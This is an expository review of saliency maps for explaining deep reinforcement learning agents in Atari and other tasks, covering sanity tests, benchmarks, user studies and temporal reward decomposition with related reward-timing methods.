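In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for image classifiers that the ball-painting program would fail. The test replaces the weights in the network's output layer with random numbers, draws the map again and compares it with the original. It then randomizes the layer below as well, and so on until all the learned weights are gone. A map that hardly changes can't depend much on what the network learned. According to Huber and colleagues, some gradient-based methods failed this test, and Sixt and colleagues later found failures among methods that, like LRP, pass relevance back through the network.

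A saliency method can pass the test without showing what the agent uses. For example, a program that used the trained weights to generate random specks would pass, because new weights would produce new specks. Huber and colleagues therefore use the test only to identify methods that don't work at all.

A failure can also be interpreted in more than one way, and Yona and Greenfeld (2021) and Hedström and colleagues (2024) revisited the test. Two maps can look alike because of the image itself. If a frame contains only a bright ball on a black background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to the ball. The result also depends on the measure of similarity.

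Huber and colleagues were the first to run the test on a range of perturbation methods. They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and used 1,000 frames from each game. The five methods were occlusion, RISE, LIME, SARFA and the local blurring of Greydanus and colleagues. They compared maps by the ranking of their pixels, the structure of small patches, and the edges. On average, pairs of random maps scored below 0.04 on all three measures.

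LIME's maps changed as they should by the first two measures, but their edges stayed much the same. This is likely because the outlines of LIME's superpixels appear in every map of a frame, whatever the weights are, so the failure probably comes from the similarity measure.

Local blurring had a more serious problem. Randomizing the output layer had little effect on its maps, even though that layer turns the network's features into action values. Covering spots with black instead of blurring them gave much the same result. But when Huber and colleagues scored each spot by its effect on only the chosen action's value, the maps depended much more on the output layer.

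A small example shows why the original formula can miss the output layer. Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons. Blurring the ball changes the first neuron by 3, and blurring the score display changes the second by 1. In the trained network, the value of moving left equals the first neuron and the value of moving right equals the second. Now swap the two connections:

| | Ball | Score display |
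|---|---|---|
| Change in the value of left, trained weights | 3 | 0 |
| Change in the value of left, swapped weights | 0 | 1 |
| Half the squared change over both actions, trained weights | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Half the squared change over both actions, swapped weights | 4.5 | 0.5 |

After the swap, the value of moving left depends on a different object, but the score that sums over both actions is unchanged. Random weights don't produce an exact swap, but summing squared changes over many actions has a similar effect. The total mostly reflects how much the hidden layer changed and contains little information about how the output layer converted that change into action values.

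This weakness applies to the formula that sums over actions. Greydanus and colleagues used only the change in V for a critic, and the benchmark did not test that version because DQN has no critic.

### Uncovering the most important pixels first

To test whether the maps predict the effect of changing the input, Huber and colleagues started with a fully covered frame and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranked highest. If the ranking is right, the network's output should rise early, so the area under the output curve should be large.

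They measured two outputs. One was the value of the chosen action, divided by its value for the full frame. They treated this as a test of the state value. The other was the advantage, meaning the chosen action's value minus the average over all actions. These are the Huber and colleagues results when the frame started out black, with one of three versions of LIME and, for comparison, maps that ranked the pixels at random:

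| Game and output | Occlusion | Local blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 6.12 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
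| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

SARFA did best on the advantage in every game except Breakout. For the value, occlusion did best by a clear margin in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, while LIME did best in Breakout and narrowly in Space Invaders. Scores varied a lot between frames. LIME's average of 6.12 for Breakout, for example, has a standard deviation of 9.7.

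The difference between the two outputs fits SARFA's purpose, leaving out features that affect all actions alike. In the Ms. Pac-Man maps the researchers examined, SARFA never highlighted the displayed score, while the other four methods often did. As in Enduro, the score matters for the predicted return but not for the choice of direction, so using SARFA to explain V would leave out relevant information.

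The rankings changed when the frame started as random noise instead of black. In Ms. Pac-Man, the value score for black occlusion fell from 3.08 to 0.54, while a random map scored 0.85. Occlusion with grey squares scored 2.98 on the noise version but did about as well as a random map on the black version. A method can thus score well because it covers pixels the same way the test does. RISE was the least sensitive to the starting frame and had the best value scores on noise in three games. Huber and colleagues therefore recommend it, along with occlusion, for state values. But its lead over a random map was small in two of those games, at 1.1 to 0.85 in Ms. Pac-Man and 0.92 to 0.88 in Frostbite.

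They had also tuned the methods on the same kind of test, trying 4,918 combinations of settings on ten frames and keeping the best that took at most three seconds per map. This was fair to the methods, but the table therefore shows how well they do when tuned for this kind of test. The methods may do worse with settings chosen because the maps look good.

### From bright pixels to claims about behavior

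Huber and colleagues tested whether a map matches the network. People often want to draw further conclusions, such as that an agent is aiming at a tunnel. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* examined how researchers had reached such conclusions. Of 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map, 11 used the maps to make claims about an agent's behavior. Those 11 papers contained 46 such claims, all about Atari games.

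All 46 claims relied on reading the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behavior. Only three came with additional experimental evidence. For one of these, the evidence was just more maps from repeated runs of the game. For the other two, researchers changed what was on the screen and watched how the agent responded. Some of the other claims were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

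*Exploratory Not Explanatory* recommends making such claims testable by stating which object is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it and what behavior should result. The researchers did this for three claims of their own, using agents trained with A2C, an algorithm closely related to A3C. They edited the game's state in Toybox and made gradient, blur and object saliency maps of the resulting frames.

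They claimed that the Breakout agent recognizes a partly finished tunnel and steers the ball towards it. If so, moving the wall sideways should move the saliency with the tunnel. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. The paddle was on the right, so the researchers also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left. The saliency still didn't move with the tunnel, either then or when they mirrored the bricks, alone or together with the ball and paddle.

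This is good evidence that the agent does not aim at tunnels in general, but much weaker evidence against the map, because nothing in the agent's training requires it to treat the two sides of the screen alike. The network's later layers have separate weights for different positions, and an agent that nearly always tunnels on one side gets little practice with tunnels on the other.

If filling in the tunnel lowered V by 3 in the original frame but by only 0.5 in the mirrored one, a map that is bright in the first frame and dim in the second would be correct, and the viewer would be wrong to assume that the two tunnels are equally valuable. Huber and colleagues make a similar criticism, that the experiment can't distinguish a faulty map from a misreading of a correct one. Distinguishing them would require filling in the tunnel in both frames and comparing the changes in V with the two maps.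 Continuing play from both states would also show whether the two tunnels are worth the same to this agent.

Even if the saliency had followed the tunnel in the symmetry test, this would not have shown that the agent was steering the ball towards it. The agent might just have been responding to any gap in a row of bricks.

### Altering the score and moving the enemies

The other two claims concerned Amidar, a game in which the player tries to cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers proposed that the agent used the score to track where it was on its route, which is possible because the game unfolds the same way every time.

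They altered the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps, fixed it at a number up to 200, or made it count down from 3,000. They then followed the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples.

All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. But the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as in normal play. The correlations between change in reward and change in object saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one of the four was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that saliency doesn't determine behavior, since similar maps occurred with very different results.

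Changing the score did harm the agent's play, so the map was still right that the score mattered, which is surprising. But the map couldn't show how the agent used the score or what would happen if the score were wrong. Object saliency measures the effect of hiding the score in a single frame, while a visible but misleading score can harm play quite differently over hundreds of steps. The harm also doesn't prove that the agent used the score as a guide, because a display that starts at 3,000 may disrupt the network simply by being unfamiliar.

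The last claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to watch for nearby ones. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, two of the five enemies showed a statistically significant correlation between distance and saliency, but both correlations were weak and had opposite signs (0.12 and −0.28). The paper lists a third correlation as −0.298, which is probably a misprint, because its p-value of 0.35 fits −0.030. When the researchers moved salient enemies closer or further away, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04, and none was significant. Gradient and blur maps led to the same conclusion.

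Here the researchers' impression from watching the maps was wrong, and plotting the numbers would have been enough to show this. But the result doesn't show that the agent ignores enemies. Distance across the screen may be a poor measure of danger in a maze, where a nearby enemy in another passage can be harmless. An agent that has learned a safe route through a predictable game may also have little reason to track how close the enemies are.

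*Exploratory Not Explanatory* concludes that saliency maps are a tool for exploring, not explaining. The evidence supports this as practical advice, since the maps suggested three plausible explanations and none was fully confirmed by testing. However, the experiments covered only two games and mostly tested people's interpretations of the maps rather than the maps themselves. The CoinRun researchers had followed much the same advice when they edited the network to check what their maps suggested, and their results supported the buzzsaw explanation.

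### Comparing many agents instead of interpreting one map

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first posted in November 2025 and since revised, researchers try to turn saliency maps into measurements that can support an explanation. They calculate each object's share of the saliency, summed over 50 frames, and call it attention. They compare agents that differ in one respect, track attention through training, and check their conclusions with behavioral tests and other saliency methods.

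They mainly use LRP, in two stages. The first stage finds which neurons k in the last hidden layer matter for the output in frame x, keeping enough of them to cover 90% of the relevance. The second traces each of those neurons back to the pixels of object o. The object's total is

h(o) = (1/|X|) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

where X is the set of frames, Rₖ is the neuron's relevance to the output and Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the object's relevance to the neuron. Because every agent gets the same 50 frames, a change in the totals during training must come from the weights. This rules out a method that merely traces the edges in the picture, much as the randomization test does.

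The totals don't isolate the value estimate, because the last hidden layer in the actor-critic agents feeds both the actor and the critic. For the Atari games, the researchers also used the α1β0 rule, which can leave out whatever lowers the output.

#### Four learning algorithms in Atari games

The first case study compared two actor-critic methods, A2C and PPO, with DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns. The researchers trained ten agents with each algorithm on each of four games. In Breakout, all the agents soon shifted from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before their scores had improved much. Later, the bricks' share rose to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed around 20% for A2C and PPO.

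If these shares reflect what the agents use, changing the look of the bricks should hurt DQN and QR-DQN more than A2C and PPO. When the bricks' color changed, DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all of their reward during training, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This is the strongest result in the paper because it confirmed a prediction, based on the maps, about which agents would fail.

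DQN's dependence on the bricks seems to come partly from its replay buffer, which is its memory of past steps. When the researchers increased the buffer's size from 100 to 1,000,000 steps, the bricks' share rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recolored bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN. DQN learns only values, and the remaining bricks help to predict the return, but this does not seem enough to explain the dependence, because A2C and PPO also train a critic through the same hidden layer.

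The profiles differed between algorithms in all four games. On a scale where 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation, the scores were 0.80 for Pong, 0.88 for Space Invaders, 0.90 for Breakout and 0.93 for Ms. Pac-Man. Each had a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with the test's 99 random reshufflings.

#### Reward design in Pong

The second case study used a custom version of Pong to see how the reward affects what an agent uses. In the baseline game, the agent gets 1 point for getting the ball past its opponent and loses 1 for missing it. The distractor game adds a second ball that earns no points. In the dual game, the agent also gains 1 point each time it hits the second ball with its paddle and loses 1 for missing it.

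Among 50 A2C agents trained on each version, the first ball had the larger share in the distractor game, and the second ball did in the dual game. The separation between the two groups was 0.97. Twenty agents from each version then played 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. They mostly went for the ball with the larger share. Agents from the distractor game still hit the useless ball some of the time, which matches the share it kept in their profiles. Swapping the balls' colors did not change the pattern.

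The reward clearly seems to matter, but the two games also differ in their physics. The second ball bounces off the opponent's paddle in the distractor game but passes straight through it in the dual game. The two balls' rewards also arrive at different times. Hitting the second ball earns a reward immediately, whereas the first ball has to cross the screen and get past an opponent programmed to follow it. The larger share for the second ball could reflect how soon, how often or how reliably it is rewarded, and the experiment doesn't separate these.

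#### Vision and body sense in a simulated arm

In the third case study, PPO agents controlled a simulated arm with 26 muscles and 5 joints. They received images and proprioception, which is information about the body's own position and movement. In one task, they had to park a remote-controlled car with a joystick. Early in training, most of the reward came from reaching the joystick, and the share of proprioception rose. Once the reward came from parking, the share of vision grew.

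In the other task, agents had to press whichever of four buttons matched the color on a display. They relied more on proprioception than on vision, perhaps because the buttons were always in the same place. The researchers therefore trained ten more agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimeters. The buttons' share was significantly larger for these agents (p = 0.009).

This fits the idea that the original agents had memorized the positions, but moving the buttons also made the task much harder. Agents trained with moving buttons averaged −4.5, compared with 76.4 for those with fixed buttons, so the difference may partly reflect unfinished learning. Moving the buttons for agents that had trained with fixed ones would be a more direct test. The plain gradient method also gave the moving buttons a larger share on average, but the difference wasn't statistically conclusive.

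#### How much depends on the saliency method

The researchers repeated their main Atari and Pong analyses with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and local blurring. The broad patterns held, including the emphasis on bricks in DQN and QR-DQN and the preferred ball in each version of Pong, but the sizes of the shares changed. In Pong, all three methods put more than 60% of their saliency on the background, and in Breakout, SmoothGrad raised the bricks' share for A2C and PPO. The researchers preferred LRP because it put more relevance on objects, which makes the totals easier to work with but not necessarily more faithful.

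The shares also depend on what the objects look like. Doubling the size of the ball in Pong increased its share even before the agent had learned anything. A ball with a 40% share therefore isn't necessarily twice as important as a paddle with 20%. It is safer to compare the same object in the same frames across different agents, as the Breakout experiment did.

Like object saliency maps, the totals can't reveal that an agent uses something nobody labeled. They also don't show relations, such as the distance between the ball and the paddle, or whether the map of a particular frame is right. They do answer the criticism in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* for general claims about groups of agents, provided that a behavioral test supports each claim.

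### Whether maps help people understand an agent

An accurate map may still be hard to use. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 124 people, none of whom had majored in computer science or taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it controlled a tank and chose which of several objects to attack. The participants predicted each of the agent's 14 choices before seeing it.

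The agent had a separate action-value network for each of six types of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and it chose the action with the highest total value. Separate networks allowed two kinds of explanation. Reward bars showed how much of each type of reward the agent expected from each action. Saliency maps showed how much the prediction for one type changed when the researchers altered an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy or a large fort into a small one. The maps separated rewards by type, not by how soon they would arrive.

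One group saw the maps, one saw the bars, one saw both and one saw neither. At the end, all the participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions against four basic points, such as that the agent tries to maximize its score:

| Comparison of description scores | p-value |
|---|---|
| Both explanations compared with neither | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw reward bars compared with everyone who did not | 0.012 |
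| Everyone who saw saliency maps compared with everyone who did not | 0.086 |

People who saw the maps did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The reward bars had a clearer effect and also revealed a flaw in the agent. During training, it sometimes attacked its own side at random, and its value estimates still included the expected loss from these attacks after the random moves had stopped. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars.

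More explanation didn't reliably lead to better predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars did worst, and the group that saw neither did best. Some participants with both tried to take everything into account when a simple rule, such as attacking the weakest enemy, would have given the right answer. People who saw the reward bars also found the task more mentally demanding than those who saw only the maps.

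Towers set a different task in the 2025 thesis, which was to work out what an agent is trying to do. He trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One ate dots, one ate energy pills and ghosts, one tried to survive and one tried to lose a life. In each question, 100 participants saw a frame and an explanation of the agent's decision, and chose among the four goals. Every participant answered four questions with each type of explanation, so each type received 400 answers:

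| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in similar past situations | 53.0% |
| Text summary of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

With 400 answers, 22.5% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Participants did especially badly with the agent that tried to lose a life. Only 16% identified it from the saliency map, while 37% thought it was eating dots. This may be partly because a map can highlight a ghost without showing whether the agent is running from it or towards it.

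The maps may still have been faithful, since even a perfect map might not contain enough information to work out a goal from one frame. SARFA's maps had helped chess players find good moves, but that is a different task. People's confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right, so asking viewers if an explanation is clear is a poor substitute for testing them.

GPT-4o, a language model, wrote the text summaries from a list of the agent's predictions of its next 40 rewards. The summaries worked well mainly for the agent that tried to lose a life, which participants identified about half of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants could recognize it from the summary. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to guessing, probably because people had trouble linking the size and timing of rewards to a goal. The study didn't include saliency maps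 for rewards at particular distances, so it doesn't show whether such maps would help people.

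## Predicting rewards separately for each future time step

Mapping which features matter for the reward expected 40 steps from now requires a network output that predicts only that reward. Saulières lists ten works that explain an agent's actions by the rewards it expects, but many split the total reward by type instead of by time.

### What reward distance means

Reward distance is the number of time steps between now and the reward that an output predicts. The reward for the action the agent is about to take is at distance 0. In the drone example, the coins are at distances 1 to 4 and the treasure chest is at distance 4. To see how reward distance affects saliency, one holds the observation and the network's weights fixed and changes only which future reward the output predicts.

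The horizon of a value estimate determines which future rewards it adds together and how much weight each gets. A cut-off of 40 steps includes the rewards at distances 0 to 39, and raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 gives the later ones more weight. Changing the cut-off or γ changes the total, but a saliency map of that total still combines each feature's importance for near and distant rewards.

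The age of a frame does not determine how distant a reward it helps predict. A saliency map may show that the value depends mainly on the oldest of the four frames in a DQN observation, but this does not reveal whether the predicted reward is immediate or distant. The ball's position three frames ago can help predict an immediate reward because it helps establish where the ball is heading now, while the newest frame may show a wall that matters for several seconds.

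Maps also change during a game and during training. In the Breakout sequence that Greydanus and colleagues recorded, the wall became salient to the critic around the time the agent began to tunnel, but each map explained the total value for a different frame. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the bricks became more salient in the same 50 frames because the network's weights had changed.

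### Temporal reward decomposition

In temporal reward decomposition (TRD), Towers and colleagues replace each action value with a list of N + 1 numbers. The first N are the expected rewards at distances 0 to N − 1, each with its usual discount:

qₖ(s,a) = γᵏ · E[rₜ₊ₖ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a], for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1

The last number, L(s,a), is the expected discounted sum of all rewards from distance N onwards. An agent with four actions and N = 40 therefore needs 4 × 41 = 164 outputs instead of 4. A state value can be split in the same way, with expectations that depend only on s.

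In the drone example, with γ = 0.95 and N = 4, the lists are:

| Route | q₀ | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ | L | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down, to the coins | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up, to the chest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The sums are the ordinary action values, and the agent still chooses the action with the highest sum.

The proof that the list always adds up to the ordinary value uses the linearity of expectation, the rule that E[X + Y] = E[X] + E[Y]. Start with Q(s,a) = E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …] and separate the first reward:

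Q(s,a) = E[rₜ] + E[γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …]

Doing this N times gives

Q(s,a) = q₀ + q₁ + … + qₖ + L, with k = N − 1

The rule holds even when the rewards depend on each other. Suppose the ball will break one brick, either at distance 6 or at distance 7, with equal probability. The expected reward is 0.5 at each distance, and the two correctly add up to one brick, although the two rewards can never both occur. One cannot recover the list of expected rewards from an ordinary value, so a network has to learn the list.

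### Training each output on its own target

The training method relies on the fact that a reward five steps away now will be four steps away at the next step. After the agent takes action a, receives reward r and reaches state s′, the targets are

q₀(s,a) → r

qₖ(s,a) → γ · qₖ₋₁(s′,a′), for k = 1, …, N − 1

L(s,a) → γ · (qₖ(s′,a′) + L(s′,a′)), with k = N − 1

The next action a′ is the one whose outputs have the highest total in s′. Training reduces the squared error of each output separately. The targets sum to r + γQ(s′,a′), the usual DQN target, so the method only divides that target among the outputs.

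For example, suppose the drone has taken its first step down and has not yet collected a coin. If the network already predicts the rewards from its new position correctly, it outputs [1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0]. The first target is the reward just received, which is 0, and the other four are the network's first four outputs multiplied by 0.95. The targets are therefore [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81], the same as the list for the coin route in the table.

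Towers and colleagues tried applying DQN's original training target to the sum of the outputs, but the outputs did not converge to the separate rewards. The squared error (Σqₖ − y)², with L included in the sum, has the same derivative for every output, 2(Σqₖ − y). Training therefore pushes all the outputs up or down together, regardless of when the reward arrived. If five independent outputs all started at 0 and the correct total was 3.52, each would end up at 0.70, which would bring the error to zero without showing when the rewards arrived.

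With separate targets, information about a distant reward still moves back one step at a time, as in ordinary value learning. The output for distance 39 is trained on the next step's output for distance 38, which is trained in the same way on the output for distance 37, so errors in the outputs for short distances can spread to those for longer distances.

### Grouping several steps together

Long tasks would need very many outputs, so Towers and colleagues also let each output cover w consecutive rewards. With N outputs of width w, the network predicts the next N × w rewards. It could cover 30 steps with 30 outputs of width 1 or six of width 5. With N = 2 and w = 2, the drone's lists become [0.95, 1.76, 0.81] for the coins and [0, 0, 3.26] for the chest. The sums are unchanged, but the list no longer shows which of the two steps in a group brings the reward.

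To train these outputs, the program adds up the first w rewards, then takes the predictions from the state w steps later and multiplies them by γʷ. The printed loss formula adds up w + 1 undiscounted rewards, which doesn't match the definition of the outputs and is presumably a mistake.

Grouping time steps reduces the share of the value left in L. For a constant reward that never ends and γ = 0.99, 40 outputs that each predict a single step leave about two thirds of the value in L. With w = 6, 40 outputs cover 240 steps and leave only 9% in L.

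In his thesis, Towers names sparse rewards as the main limitation of the method. In CoinRun, for example, the only reward comes at the end of a level, so for most of the level all 40 separate outputs would be close to zero and L would contain nearly the whole value. Towers doubts that adding more outputs would solve this, because noise would make the small predictions hard to interpret.

### Retraining Atari agents

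Towers and colleagues used published DQN agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man as teachers for new networks with TRD outputs. Each new network trained for 1 million steps on its teacher's stored experience, then for 4 million steps on its own play. The training loss combined the TRD loss with a penalty for choosing actions with different probabilities from the teacher's.

They tried values of N from 5 to 25 with w = 1, values of w from 1 to 5 with N = 5, and five ways of covering 24 steps, from 24 outputs of width 1 to four of width 6. They trained every version three times on each game. With every setting, the new agents scored close to their teachers. Among the five 24-step versions, those with smaller widths did better early in training, but the difference later disappeared.

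For one run with N = 25 and w = 1, they also reported the final scores:

| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The retrained agents scored 3% to 13% higher, but this comes from a single run, and they also had extra training and their teachers' experience to learn from. The results therefore show only that TRD need not harm play. Training was about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274, partly because the teacher ran alongside the new network.

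Towers had expected a larger N to make training harder. He suggests that the teacher's stored experience may have kept the separate outputs from diverging, so the results might not carry over to agents trained from scratch. For their explanations, the researchers used agents with N = 40, which is outside the range they tested systematically.

### What the separate forecasts look like

Because DQN trains on clipped rewards, the reward at each step in these three games is either 0 or 1. Dividing qₖ by γᵏ therefore gives the predicted probability of a reward at that step. The plots number the rewards from t+1 to t+40, where t+1 is the reward for the action the agent is about to take.

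In one Space Invaders frame, the agent predicted rewards every eight or nine steps. The first two formed clear peaks at t+6 and t+15, the third was spread over t+23 and t+24, and the fourth over t+30 to t+40. In a Ms. Pac-Man frame, the agent predicted rewards about every three steps, with sharp peaks until around t+25. The timing becomes less certain further ahead, which makes sense because the games and the agent's moves are partly random.

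A spread-out forecast can mean different things. Probabilities of 0.5 at two neighboring steps could mean that exactly one reward will come and only its timing is uncertain, or that there will be either two rewards or none, with equal probability. The TRD outputs are the same in both cases because they contain only an average for each step, not how the steps are related.

The forecasts also help to compare actions. In one Seaquest frame, the predicted reward peaked earlier for firing immediately than for waiting, but the two forecasts were nearly the same afterward. Waiting would apparently delay one reward without affecting later ones. The difference between two ordinary action values could not show this.

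Some of the predictions are imperfect. One Breakout forecast reached 1.03, although a clipped reward can't exceed 1. Towers told the language model that summarized the forecasts to ignore values near zero because they were noisy. A saliency map of an imperfect prediction can still look convincing, especially if the program rescales every map so that its highest score gets the brightest color.

### Whether a retrained agent explains the original

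Towers argues that a retrained agent can either replace the original or be used to explain it, since the two have similar scores and action values. Replacing the original is the simpler case because the retrained agent's forecasts are part of how it makes decisions. It chooses its actions by the sum of those forecasts.

Using the new network to explain the original requires more evidence. Two agents can earn the same score while making different choices in many frames. Even if their choices and values agree, they may depend on different features, like the two road-sign networks that made identical predictions, one from the distance and the other from the arrow. Training with the teacher doesn't prevent this, because the teacher influences which actions the new network chooses, not which features it uses.

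The extra outputs may change what the network learns. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) found that learning values over several time horizons at once often improved Rainbow, a strong value-based agent. If extra predictions can improve an agent, they can presumably also change the features in the layers that all the outputs share.

One could test whether the retrained network matches the original by giving both the same frames and comparing their chosen actions and their saliency maps for the total value. If these maps disagree, the retrained network's maps for separate rewards are poor evidence about the original. Another option is to freeze the original network and train only a new set of outputs on its last hidden layer, with the original agent choosing the next action a′. The gradients would then pass through the original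 features, but those features may not contain enough information about timing, since the original network only had to predict totals.

### Other ways to separate rewards by time

TRD isn't the only way to find out when an agent's rewards should arrive. The methods differ in whether a gradient can flow from the predicted reward back to the observation, which gradient-based saliency maps require:

| Method | What it needs | What it gives | Gradient to the observation |
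|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal reward decomposition | An agent trained with N + 1 outputs per action | Expected reward for each step or group of steps, plus the remainder | Yes |
| Fixed-horizon learning | One value output per horizon | Expected reward for one step, by subtraction | Yes, with a neural network |
| Temporal policy decomposition | A finished policy and a separately trained predictor | Expected reward or chance of an event at each step | Not in the version tested, which used tables |
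| Several discount factors | One value output per discount factor | Totals that emphasize different distances | Yes |
| Simulated rollouts | The agent and a simulator | Rewards in simulated play | Usually not |

#### Fixed-horizon learning

De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate value for each number of steps h:

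Vʰ(s) = E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₜ₊ₕ₋₁ | sₜ = s]

The target for Vʰ(s) is r + γVʰ⁻¹(s′), and V⁰ is always 0. Subtracting neighboring horizons leaves the expected reward at a single distance:

Vʰ⁺¹(s) − Vʰ(s) = γʰ · E[rₜ₊ₕ | sₜ = s]

On the drone's coin route, the values for horizons 1 to 5 are 0, 0.95, 1.85, 2.71 and 3.52. The difference between the last two is 0.81, the discounted value of the final coin. For a fixed policy, the method therefore gives the same information as TRD, except for rewards beyond the longest horizon.

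De Asis and colleagues wanted to make learning more stable. They trained the value for each horizon on the value for the next shorter one, and the shortest directly on the reward, so no value was its own target. In a lunar-landing game, they compared DQN with a network that predicted 64 horizons from shared hidden layers. Over 30 runs, the fixed-horizon agent learned more steadily and did better overall. TRD has the same structure except for L, which is still trained partly on its own later predictions.

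Subtraction can make the forecasts noisy. If two neighboring values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.42. By comparison, a guaranteed reward of 1 at distance 40 contributes only 0.67 to the value when γ = 0.99. If the outputs share a network, their errors may be similar enough to mostly cancel, but training doesn't guarantee this. A saliency map requires subtracting the outputs before taking absolute values or applying a ReLU, because those operations discard the signs that the subtraction depends on.

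A more serious complication arises when the agent learns to choose actions with these values. De Asis and colleagues calculate the values for each horizon using the actions that are best for that horizon. If the chest were worth 5 points, the best total over five rewards would be 4.07, by going up, while the best over four would be 2.71, by going down. The difference of 1.36 matches neither route's reward at distance 4, which would be 4.07 for the chest or 0.81 for the coin. TRD avoids this problem because all of its outputs use the same next action a′. In 1,000 random grid worlds, De Asis and colleagues found that the best actions for short horizons differed most from those for the longest, so the problem would mainly affect forecasts of near rewards.

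Their method also needs one update per horizon at every step. For a fixed policy, they describe a version that needs less computation because it learns only every nth horizon, but subtracting consecutive predictions then gives the total reward over n steps, much like grouping in TRD.

#### Temporal policy decomposition

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, applied fixed-horizon learning to a trained policy. They learn the policy's fixed-horizon values and then solve linear equations for the predicted reward at each step. This amounts to subtracting the values for neighboring horizons and dividing the difference by γʰ to remove the discount.

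Because the policy is fixed, the predictions for all horizons describe the same behavior. The method can also learn about actions the policy would not choose, as long as the training data include them. Averaging the rewards received h steps later would require data from the policy itself, which may rarely take those actions.

The method can predict events as well as rewards. Ruggeri and colleagues tested it on a taxi that has to pick up a passenger and deliver them without running out of fuel. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the predictor gave a high probability of pickup after four or five steps and drop-off after nine or ten. With 9 units, it predicted that the taxi would refuel first and pick up the passenger only after about 18 steps.

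The task was small enough to calculate the correct probabilities. For actions the policy chose, the mean squared errors were below 0.0005 for every type of event. But the largest individual errors averaged between 0.12 and 0.28 across the types of event, and for actions the policy did not choose, they reached 0.78. Ruggeri and colleagues consider the explanations reliable, which is reasonable on average, but a particular forecast for an action the policy did not choose could still be badly wrong.

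The tested version does not support gradient-based saliency maps. It represents each state as an integer and looks up its values in a table, so there is no gradient with respect to the taxi's position or fuel. A neural network could replace the table, but the resulting maps would show which features the separate predictor uses, and the agent might choose its actions using different ones.

#### Several discount factors

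A network can also learn several values with different discount factors. Fedus and colleagues did this partly to approximate hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt). The constant k sets how quickly the weight falls. *Separating value functions across time-scales* (2019) uses short-term estimates to help train longer-term ones, and mentions being able to inspect the shorter time-scales as a side benefit.

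Subtracting two such values removes much of the near reward, but it doesn't isolate a single distance. The weights for γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 are:

| Reward distance | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 25 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

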